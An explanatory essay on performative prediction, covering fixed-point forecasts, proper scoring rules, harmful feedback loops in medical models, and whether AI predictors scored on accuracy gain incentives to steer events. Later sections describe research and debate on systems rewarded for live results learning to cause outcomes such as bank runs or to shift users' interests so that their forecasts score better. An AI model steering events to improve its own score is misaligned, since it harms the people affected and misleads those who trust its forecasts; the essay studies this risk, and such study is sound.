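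The effort a response requires seems to matter a great deal. Choosing a different search result takes no effort, voting takes an hour or so, and keeping a struggling teenager in school can take years of work by several people. The measured effects shrink or become less certain in roughly that order, but the studies differ too much for this to be more than suggestive. A counsellor who believes an accurate warning may still be unable to keep the pupil in school. In Wisconsin, a tenth of all dropouts came from five schools, and Perdomo and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, rather than identifying the pupils at risk.

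Finally, a prediction can have a large effect without persuading anybody if software or a fixed rule acts on it. Search engine users see only the page that the software has arranged, not the predictions behind the ranking. In the box game, the rules left the second box empty whenever the AI predicted that a player would take both. Portfolio insurance committed its users to selling as prices fell. In Wisconsin, by contrast, somebody had to log on, read the label, decide to help and find the money. An AI forecaster may have no means of acting on its own, but a bank could connect it directly to its lending software. A forecast that a company would fail could then cut off the company's credit, and so help it to fail, before anyone had read the forecast.

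## Can a prediction still be correct if publishing it changes the outcome?

Suppose the chance of a traffic jam tomorrow is 90%, but publishing that figure persuades many drivers to stay at home, which lowers that chance and makes the figure wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so would necessarily invalidate itself. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone.

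Such a forecast can still be correct, even though Morgenstern was right that it changes the outcome. A forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance and look for a number that will be correct once people have reacted to it. In terms of the reaction function f, this is a number p for which f(p) = p, called a *fixed point*.

Two papers in 1954 showed that a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is published, exists under a fairly mild condition. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both papers required the reaction function, which gives the outcome for each published forecast, to be *continuous*,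 so that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

### Why a correct forecast exists

A square graph shows this for a single probability. The horizontal axis is the published probability, and the vertical axis is the true probability once people have seen the forecast. Both run from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is correct wherever the reaction function meets that diagonal.

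At the left edge of the square, the published probability is 0 and the true probability can't be lower, so the function starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the published probability is 1 and the true probability can't be higher, so the function ends on or below it. If the function has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The pencil argument is not enough when several forecasts affect one another, such as forecasts of the prices of many goods. The 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends the result to any number of quantities.

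One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so a candidate's share can't change smoothly. This hardly matters if voters change their minds one at a time. In an election with 1,000 voters, each change moves the result by a tenth of a percentage point, so some forecast will be correct to within a tenth of a point. The objection matters much more if many people change their behaviour at the same published number.

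### A traffic forecast

Suppose that the true chance of a traffic jam is 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the published chance. For every ten percentage points added to the forecast, enough drivers stay at home to lower the true chance by six points. If the forecaster ignores this reaction and publishes 0.9, the true chance falls to 0.36. To find a forecast that will still be correct after it is published, the forecaster solves p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. If the forecaster publishes 0.5625, enough drivers stay at home to make the true chance 0.5625 too.

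This forecast is exactly right, although it has reduced the chance of a jam by more than a third. A forecast can therefore be correct and still influence the outcome it predicts.

The forecaster could also reach this number by trial and error, each day publishing the previous day's true chance. The forecasts would then be 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49, 0.606 and so on, alternately too high and too low. The slope of the reaction function is −0.6, so each forecast is 0.6 times as far from the fixed point as the one before. After ten corrections, the forecast is within about 0.2 percentage points of 56.25%.

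Repeated correction can fail if the reaction is too strong. If publishing a forecast p made the true chance 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 would be correct. With an even steeper slope, corrections can move the forecast further from the fixed point. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.9 for any forecast up to 0.4, falls steadily to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and stays at 0.1 after that. The fixed point is again 0.5, but the slope there is −4. A forecaster who starts at 0.51 would next publish 0.46, then 0.66, then 0.1, and then alternate between 0.9 and 0.1.

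Smaller corrections solve this problem. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from 0.51 towards 0.46, the next forecast is 0.5. But smaller corrections don't help when a forecast is so strongly self-fulfilling that the reaction function has a slope greater than 1. Each correction then moves the forecast further from the fixed point in the same direction, and making the corrections smaller only slows this down. The forecasts may settle at a different fixed point, since a reaction function can cross the diagonal more than once. For a bank, both a low and a high forecast of failure might come true. Heitzig considers having several correct answers a more serious problem than having none.

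### Must the forecaster know how people will react?

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, one that nobody else sees, and that publishing it would add no great difficulty in principle. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct public forecast may exist without the forecaster being able to find it. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast.

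In the traffic example, suppose drivers react only half as strongly as the forecaster expects, so the true chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.3p. The forecaster publishes 56%, but the true chance is then 73%. The correct forecast would have been 69%. A forecaster who publishes every morning can discover from the errors that drivers react less than expected, but one predicting a single election or war can't learn this way.

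Palacio-Vera's own model has two main types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road when they expect it to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after getting them wrong. If there are enough hermits, the model settles down by itself, and a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can make a correct public one without knowing how far people believe it. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't. A trusted forecaster who knows nothing about a bank's accounts could therefore correctly announce that it will fail.

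The existence result may not carry over to a whole economy. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan modeled many connected markets with uncertain outcomes and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions are self-defeating. Both may be right, because Jordan did not show that exceptions are common.

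### When every forecast is wrong

The simplest exceptions arise when people follow a rule with a threshold. Suppose a city runs free buses whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more. The chance of a jam is 80% without the buses and 10% with them. On the graph, the reaction function stays at 0.8 until the published probability reaches 0.5, where it drops to 0.1. The drop takes it from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so there is no fixed point. Any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because the buses then run and the true chance is 10%, and any lower forecast is too low, because the true chance stays at 80%.

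Smaller corrections don't help here, but mixing two forecasts can make them correct on average. The forecaster publishes 49.9% on four days in seven, chosen at random, and 50% on the other three. When the forecast is 49.9%, the buses stay in the depot and the chance of a jam is 80%. When it is 50%, the buses run and the chance is 10%. An average week has 3.2 jams on the four days without buses and 0.3 on the three days with them, or 3.5 in total. Jams therefore occur on 50% of days, which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

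Each of these forecasts is badly wrong. The chance of a jam is about 30 percentage points higher than the forecast on four days and 40 points lower on three, so the errors cancel. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest whole percent sees a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance to something that happens half the time. Anyone who looked at the 49.9% days separately would discover the trick at once, and could predict jams far better than the forecaster appears to.

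### Predictions that pass every test

Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasters can always do something like this, however people react, and without knowing the reaction function in advance. This largely answers Palacio-Vera's objection for repeated forecasts.

The tests in this result check a forecaster's errors for patterns. Each test multiplies the error in each case by a weight, then checks that the results average close to zero. The weight can depend on the published number and on facts known beforehand. For example, a test that gives rainy days a weight of 1 and dry days 0 checks whether the forecasts for rainy days are too high or too low overall. In the general version of the result, the weight must change smoothly with the published number. A forecast of 49.9% therefore gets almost the same weight as one of 50%, and the errors in the bus example still nearly cancel.

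One method that Perdomo uses, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, chooses each new forecast by looking at past errors:

1. For each number it might publish, it adds up the past errors, counting a case more heavily if its circumstances and its published forecast were similar.
2. If the total at 1 suggests that forecasts there have been too low, it publishes 1. If the total at 0 suggests that forecasts there have been too high, it publishes 0.
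3. Otherwise, the total changes sign somewhere between 0 and 1, and it publishes a number at which the total is zero.

The last step uses the pencil argument again. It works even when people's reactions jump, because the total of past errors changes smoothly with the number the method considers publishing. Perdomo requires the tests to be continuous instead of people's reactions.

After many rounds, the final predictor randomly picks one of the rules it used in earlier rounds and applies it to the new case. The method is efficient in both computing time and data. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases roughly halves it. But the proof assumes that the same forecast in the same circumstances always has the same effect, which would not hold if drivers gradually lost faith in the forecasts.

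Forecasts can also pass all these tests without being informative. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly correct, but a forecaster can pass the tests by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number. The event then happens about half the time. Because the forecast is practically the same in every case, it doesn't help distinguish the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't.

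The forecaster could have done much better by this standard. A common scoring method counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. Forecasts near 50% score an average of 0.25. If the forecaster always published 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the average score would be 0.01. Always publishing 100% would give the same score, since the event would happen 99% of the time. The forecasts near 50% are the ones that pass the tests, even though they have the worst possible score here.

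### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction to machine learning, named the two standards in this example. A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its publication. It is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would score better when each is scored on the outcomes that its own publication would produce. In the example, the forecasts near 50% are stable, or arbitrarily close to stable, and forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal.

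For a single probability under the squared score, a stable forecast is the same thing as a fixed point. In the first traffic example, the fixed point is 56.25%, which has an average score of 0.2461. The optimal forecast is about 54.5%, which has a slightly better score of 0.2455. This forecast is slightly wrong, because the true chance of a jam after its publication is 57.3%. But that chance is further from even odds than 56.25%, so jams are a little easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the forecast's error worsens it.

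In a self-fulfilling case, the optimal forecast is exaggerated instead. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50% would leave a 70% chance of heads, and each extra point in the forecast raises that chance by a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is 72.2%. The optimal one is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%, so a forecaster judged only on this score would do best to overstate the chance of heads.

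Developers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after its release and seeing whether a different model would fit those data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no equally simple check, because data collected under one model don't generally reveal what would have happened under another. They compare stable models to echo chambers, where what people hear doesn't challenge what they already believe.

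### When retraining settles down

Companies often reach a stable model without trying to. They release a model, notice that its accuracy has fallen, retrain it on newer data and release it again. If people react to each version, this is like correcting the traffic forecast every day.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. Both γ and β describe the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that factor is below 1.

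For a single probability and the squared score, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the traffic example ε is 0.6, so each error was 0.6 times the one before. If the condition doesn't hold, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, an event is certain when the published probability is below a half and impossible otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

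If the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is also small, at most proportional to ε, the strength of the influence. Retraining then produces a model nearly as accurate as any model could be. This guarantee doesn't cover reactions that jump at a threshold. In Perdomo's later example of such a reaction, the stable forecasts were the worst available.

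### An accurate record can hide a large effect

A model's predictions can be correct however strongly they influence outcomes, provided they are at a fixed point, where publishing them leads to the outcomes they predict. So if the predictions match what happens after the model's release, that doesn't show they had no effect.

Suppose a lender charges higher interest to customers who seem likely to default, which makes it harder for them to repay. Their true chance of default is 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is the lender's prediction. If the lender starts with a prediction of 10% and keeps retraining its model, its predictions will go from 10% to 15% to 17.5% and so on, settling at 20%. At that point 20% of these customers default, as predicted. Half of those defaults would not have happened if the lender had predicted no risk, but the lender can't tell this from its records of predictions and defaults.

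*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model from past records that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated, while the hospital keeps giving radiotherapy to patients it doesn't help.

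To illustrate the effect on the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 20 of the second group survive that long, so using the model shortens 20 people's lives by months.

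Medical researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the model always ranked patients with slow-growing tumours higher and the gap between the groups has grown. A hospital that checked only this measure would think the model was working better than before. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models' scores on this measure could rise even without unusually large treatment effects.

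A second check, *calibration*, would detect the problem in this case. It tests whether the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its release only if using it changed no patient's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment had no effect. Their setting has two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody, so the result may not hold exactly in a real hospital.

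But the alarm would stop if the hospital retrained the model in response. The new version would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, the hospital would keep refusing to treat them, and 20% would survive. The model would be well calibrated on current patients, and its discrimination would still be 0.71 because it would rank the two groups in the same order as before. It would be performatively stable, but the harm would continue. Only a comparison with the older records, in which 40% of these patients survived, would suggest a problem.

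A hospital might also withdraw a model that helps patients, because a model that leads doctors to prevent heart attacks can look less accurate, as with a successful hurricane warning. Interpreting a change in discrimination requires knowing what doctors did before. If they used to treat everybody and now treat only patients with a good outlook, treatment has changed only for patients with a poor outlook, so a wider gap in outcomes between the groups means that those patients are doing worse. If doctors used to treat nobody, a wider gap means that the patients with a good outlook are doing better.

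In intensive care, a prediction can also prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whom doctors expect to do badly. If the doctors withdraw life support because of that prediction, the patient dies and the prediction comes true. In many cases it may have been right anyway, but the records look the same for a patient who would have died regardless and one who would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and treats both as obstacles to learning.

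A prediction that changes the outcome can become outdated without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that adds oxygen to their blood if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. If the machines later improve enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't learn this from its own records, because none of these patients receive the treatment.

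Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring a model's effect on patients with a randomised trial in which some doctors can see its predictions and others can't. The trial compares the health of the two groups of patients rather than checking predictions against outcomes, so a model could pass even if its accuracy fell after its release. The researchers noted that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrated mainly on predictive performance.

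## Does a system scored on accuracy have a reason to steer events?

The objection to prediction-only systems requires that they steer events as well as influence them. Premise 4 is that training or use selects a system's outputs by a measure that depends on what happens after publication. Premise 5 is that some outputs do better on that measure because of their effect on events. The measure is usually accuracy, and premise 5 holds for almost any accuracy score once the reaction function slopes. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how developers train and use the system, and training on records of the past doesn't satisfy it.

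### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no effect

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters. The rule is *proper* if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest belief, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The squared error from the traffic examples is strictly proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so forecasters would do best to exaggerate.

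If the published chance is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part measures how hard the event is to predict, from zero for a certain event to 0.25 for one at even odds. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. A weather forecaster can't change the first part, because the reaction function for tomorrow's rain is flat, so q stays the same whatever they publish. They can reduce only the second part, which falls to zero when they report q honestly.

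If the reaction function slopes, q becomes f(p) and the forecast affects both parts, which is why the best-scoring traffic forecast was slightly false.

### The best-scoring forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes a chance of p, the true chance becomes

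f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This invented function has three fixed points, so the AI could honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%. The quadratic score, one of the rules the paper studies, is 1 minus twice the squared error, so higher is better. The scores below are calculated separately from the function and don't appear in the paper.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected score |
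|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. The forecast that a run is certain scores highest. This forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of escaping, but the falsehood lowers the score by only about 0.006. Publishing 100% instead of 90% also frightens more depositors, which makes the run easier to predict and raises the score by about 0.078.

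The score rewards a predictable outcome, whether or not that outcome is a bank run. A forecast of 0% also scores better than the honest 10%, because it reassures depositors. It scores worse than 100% only because it leaves the outcome a little less certain. If the middle fixed point had been at 40% instead of 60%, the best forecast would have been 0%. Whether the bank fails therefore depends on a detail of how its depositors react, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone wants it to fail.

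The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers train language models with this rule. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so announcing a certain run is no longer the best choice. For the same bank, the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, which makes the true chance of a run about 94%. This forecast exaggerates less, but it still pushes the bank further towards failure than any honest one would.

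### How far the best answer strays from the truth

The bank example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions under which a dishonest forecast scores best, even if only one honest forecast exists and the reaction is fairly weak. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a smooth reaction function picked at random almost surely has no forecast strictly between 0 and 100% that is both honest and best-scoring.

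Average squared error depends on how far the forecast is from the event's true probability and on how predictable the event is. If a forecaster slightly changes an honest forecast, the error this introduces grows with the square of the change, while the effect on predictability grows in proportion to the change. The second effect is larger when the change is very small, so a small enough change in the right direction improves the score, unless the reaction function is flat at that point or the event is at exactly even odds.

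By the same reasoning, the best forecast under the quadratic score differs from the true probability by the slope of the reaction function multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%, unless the best forecast is 0 or 100%. For the biased coin in the previous section, the slope was 0.1 and the best forecast 75%, so the error was 2.5 percentage points. For any yes-or-no question, the error can't exceed half of the steepest slope. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit, about 0.22 times the steepest slope. If that slope is 0.25, the best forecast could be wrong by up to 12.5 points under the quadratic score but by less than 6 under the logarithmic one.

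Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using about 950 random rules for how a forecast changes the probabilities of those outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was about as far from the true probabilities as one that overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven.

A different scoring rule can only partly solve the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the error as small as one likes, if one knows a limit on the slope. But these rules must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, like a contract that pays an expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near a half. For questions with three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan's *Scoring Rules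 for Performative Binary Prediction* also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in Chan's model of how predictions affect events.

### When the honest answer is the problem

Requiring honest forecasts wouldn't remove the danger, because an honest forecast can lead to an outcome far from anything that would have happened without it. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to charge £10 for a lamp but, after reading a forecast of the price, always charges a penny less than the forecast. A forecast of £10 would be wrong because the shopkeeper would charge £9.99. The only correct forecast is zero, because the price can't go any lower, and the shopkeeper then gives the lamp away. If the shopkeeper instead charged a penny more than the forecast, up to the shop's maximum price of £999, the only correct forecast would be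 £999. These results don't depend on the price the shopkeeper originally planned to charge, or on whether the shopkeeper reacts by a pound or a tenth of a penny.

Few people react like this shopkeeper. A real shopkeeper would stop lowering the price once it reached the cost of the lamp, and most decisions involve several people with their own reasons. A self-confirming forecast will usually be fairly close to what would have happened anyway.

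A self-fulfilling forecast is more likely to be far from an ordinary one if it gives people a new idea about what to do. For example, a publisher might ask how many copies of a novel will sell. If the forecast is zero, the publisher may cancel the book, which makes the forecast correct. If the forecast is a million, the publisher may spend its whole advertising budget on the book, and that forecast could also come true. A model that had only given ordinary sales forecasts would probably not produce either number. A system that searched widely for forecasts that would come true might find both, so the kind of search or selection that produces the forecasts matters a great deal.

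### When a reward exists but training doesn't find it

A scoring rule affects a system only when some process uses the scores to adjust the system or choose between its outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced three terms for describing incentives. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive were not there, and *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect if the behaviour is too hard to learn.

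A system has an incentive to predict that a bank run is certain whenever a newspaper publishes the forecast and somebody records its score. Whether that incentive is hidden from the system depends mainly on whether the developers train it on the past, retrain it on outcomes that earlier forecasts affected, reward it for live results, or have it search for an answer that will come true.

### Training on the past

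In *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes prediction from "postdiction", which means guessing something that has already happened. Training a language model is mostly postdiction. Developers hide the next word of a text, the model guesses it, and they adjust the model according to how much probability it gave to the right word. Somebody has already written that word, so no guess can change it. The reaction function is therefore flat for every question, even one about a bank run, and the training can't reward a guess for its effect. This means Premise 4 is false of this kind of training.

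The same holds for a language model that developers train to forecast events, if every event in the training questions was over before the model gave its answer. This is true whether they adjust the model by calculation or by trial and error, because neither method can reward an effect that doesn't exist. The case is different if people could read the model's forecasts while the events were happening. Suppose a company releases a forecasting model in March and retrains it in September on questions about events from that summer. The events are over by September, but the correct answers to those questions may include the effects of forecasts the model made earlier.

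Byrnes noted one exception: a system could in principle corrupt the computer's memory so that a wrong guess counted as right, even though the answer was fixed. He thought that the usual training method, *backpropagation*, gives some protection against this. Backpropagation uses the program's equations to calculate how each adjustable number in the model affects the error, and those equations don't include tampering with memory. A model might find a way to tamper by chance, but backpropagation wouldn't systematically improve it, whereas trial and error would.

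### Retraining on a world that has reacted

Even if developers retrain a model on outcomes that its forecasts affected, the model doesn't learn to announce that a bank run is certain under the usual methods. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that these methods take the outcomes as given, so they lead to stable forecasts rather than optimal ones.

Suppose the newspaper's AI predicts runs at many similar banks and begins by publishing 100%. Runs then happen at 94.6% of the banks, so the developers retrain the AI to publish 94.6%, and further retraining brings the forecast down to 90%. If the AI begins at 70%, its forecast rises to 90%, and if it begins at 50%, its forecast falls to 10%. The forecast never settles at 100%, although 100% has the highest score. Many small adjustments lead to the same forecasts as complete retraining, as long as each adjustment treats the outcome as fixed.

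So this regime tends to produce an honest forecast, and the starting point determines which one. The banks could be unlucky, but not because the system prefers the outcome that is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that prediction markets behave similarly if each trader has only a small share of the market. A trader large enough to move the price has more reason to consider that effect.

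Retraining of this kind can still distort forecasts. Byrnes imagined people secretly watching a model's predictions of share prices and acting on them. Shares the model predicts will rise usually do, but those it predicts will fall often rise too, because of what the people watching do. Since its forecasts of a fall are often wrong, retraining gradually eliminates them, leaving forecasts that come true because people act on them.

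Whether this counts as steering is partly a matter of definition. The forecasts of a rise survive retraining because they come true, and they come true because of their effect. But retraining would be just as likely to keep a forecast that was right for any other reason, and it doesn't favour effects that make events more predictable. Retraining satisfies premise 4, since the training data depend on what happened after publication, but it gives much weaker support to premise 5 than the scores for the bank run suggest.

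### Rewarding live results

The incentive is much more dangerous when developers reward a system for how well its published forecasts turn out. In the simplest form of trial and error, the system publishes various forecasts and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. If it tries both 90% and 100% on many similar banks, 100% will score higher on average. These scores reflect each forecast's effect on depositors, so the system learns to cause bank runs even if it has no information about depositors.

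Oesterheld and colleagues list several methods that work this way. One is *policy gradients*, a common form of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that led to high rewards. Another is *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward for each possible output and picks the one with the highest estimate. A third is to try different settings for the training process and keep those that led to the best total score. Each model might then learn by a method that treats outcomes as fixed, but choosing between settings would still favour models that changed outcomes in ways that raised their scores.

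Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple prediction problem. In each round, a program predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for each gave the lowest expected error in that round. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second would be zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number, so it reduces total error across rounds if the second number's variance would otherwise be more than about 0.25.

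Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Their training adjusted them to reduce the error in the current round, so it did not reward them for making the next round easier. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Accuracy was measured the same way as before, but now the programs could fail the test badly. Any copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier task in later rounds, so it was more likely to survive.

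In a second test, a program played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. The researchers set it to maximise only its immediate reward, which should have led it to defect every time. Some Q-learning programs nevertheless learned to cooperate, which increased their reward in the following round. So rewarding a program only for immediate results did not reliably stop it from acting on the incentive to influence later rounds.

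The third experiment simulated a news service that recommended articles and tried to predict what users would click on. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests under any training method, but the interests changed earlier, faster and by more with population-based training. The researchers also tried moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier effects. This solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

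These small programs from 2020 show that developers can reveal a hidden incentive without changing what they measure, just by adding a step that chooses between versions. Many companies would regard that step as an ordinary part of improving a product. The programs don't show how often such a step reveals a hidden incentive in large language models.

The effect of live selection depends on how strongly forecasts influence events and how many forecasts are made. Suppose one version of the newspaper's AI publishes 90% for every bank like the one in the example, and another publishes 100%. The second scores 0.072 better on average, but scores vary a lot from bank to bank, so each version would need roughly 340 forecasts before the advantage was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. For the biased coin, where the slope is only 0.1, the best forecast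 scores about 0.0012 better than the honest one, and each version would need nearly a million forecasts to reach the same threshold.

A search engine can easily collect that many results, but there will never be that many presidential elections to compare. Live selection is therefore most likely to produce steering in systems that make huge numbers of similar predictions about things their users can easily change. For rare events, it would work slowly and unreliably unless a system could apply what it had learned from common ones.

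### Searching for an answer that will come true

The fourth possibility is that a system steers because of how it answers questions, regardless of its training data. It might consider many possible answers, predict how people would react to each, and publish one that would still be correct after they reacted. This is roughly what Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. If there is only one such answer, or fixed point, the system has no choice about which to publish.

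When there are several fixed points, the system needs another rule to choose among them. If it picks the one with the highest expected score, it will never pick one that lies between two others. For the bank, it would reject 60% in favour of 10% or 90%, because both leave less doubt about what will happen. If it weren't restricted to honest answers and chose whichever answer had the highest expected score, it would publish 100%. In both cases the system makes the choice while in use, so premises 4 and 5 hold even if every training question was settled long before.

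Developers might build such a search unintentionally. In *Self-Supervised Learning & Manipulative Predictions* (2019), Byrnes imagined asking a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells. Its operators then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and those about hematite clear. If the system chooses its answer by generating possible continuations of the whole text and picking the most plausible one, it may name hematite because the articles that follow will be easier to predict. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on what text it receives next.

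A reader using the name interstice replied that a consistent system wouldn't make this mistake. If it answers "pyrite", some article about pyrite is certain to follow, even if it's hard to guess which one. The low probability of each particular article therefore shouldn't lower the probability of the answer "pyrite". A program that picks the single most probable long text can have this bias, but one that draws each word according to its probability doesn't. Byrnes accepted that the reasoning in his example was illogical, but he still expected that a practical system, relying on rough shortcuts, might sometimes reason that way.

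### Could a predictor start steering without being trained to?

The hardest case is a very capable system that was trained only on past data and is not rewarded for live results. Much of the discussion of this case concerns the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine from a 2019 story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, and whether it would take account of its own influence once people began to act on its answers.

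*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) suggests that a system scored on accuracy might not treat itself as special. Its model of the world could include a machine that makes accurate predictions, without linking that machine to the calculation the system is running. The system would then have no particular reason to choose an answer for its effect on events.

Byrnes argued in 2021 that training improves a model in small steps, each of which must reduce its error. On old data, a model that began to consider the outside effects of its answers would predict no better than before, so training would not encourage the first step. He compared these effects to a tornado that a butterfly happens to cause, which may be real but doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings. Interstice made a related point that training discourages a language model from producing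 an odd word to make later words easier to guess, because the odd word itself counts as an error.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that a model can acquire a tendency without being rewarded for it. Training tends to find simple models that perform well, and the simplest good predictor might also be able to plan and pursue goals. Byrnes thought that a model unable to plan in the real world would be simpler and would predict old data equally well. Hubinger argued that planning would add little complexity, because a good predictor already needs most of the same abilities, such as modelling the world and comparing strategies. Byrnes described his view as a low-confidence hunch, and he was discussing one component of a larger AI rather than a system that publishes forecasts.

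Neither side had experiments on a model of this kind, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about what training is likely to find. Byrnes has the stronger argument about incentives, because training on old data doesn't reward steering. But the lack of a reward doesn't guarantee that the model won't steer. Krueger and colleagues made the same point in a footnote, where they noted that a system may still do something by accident without an incentive.

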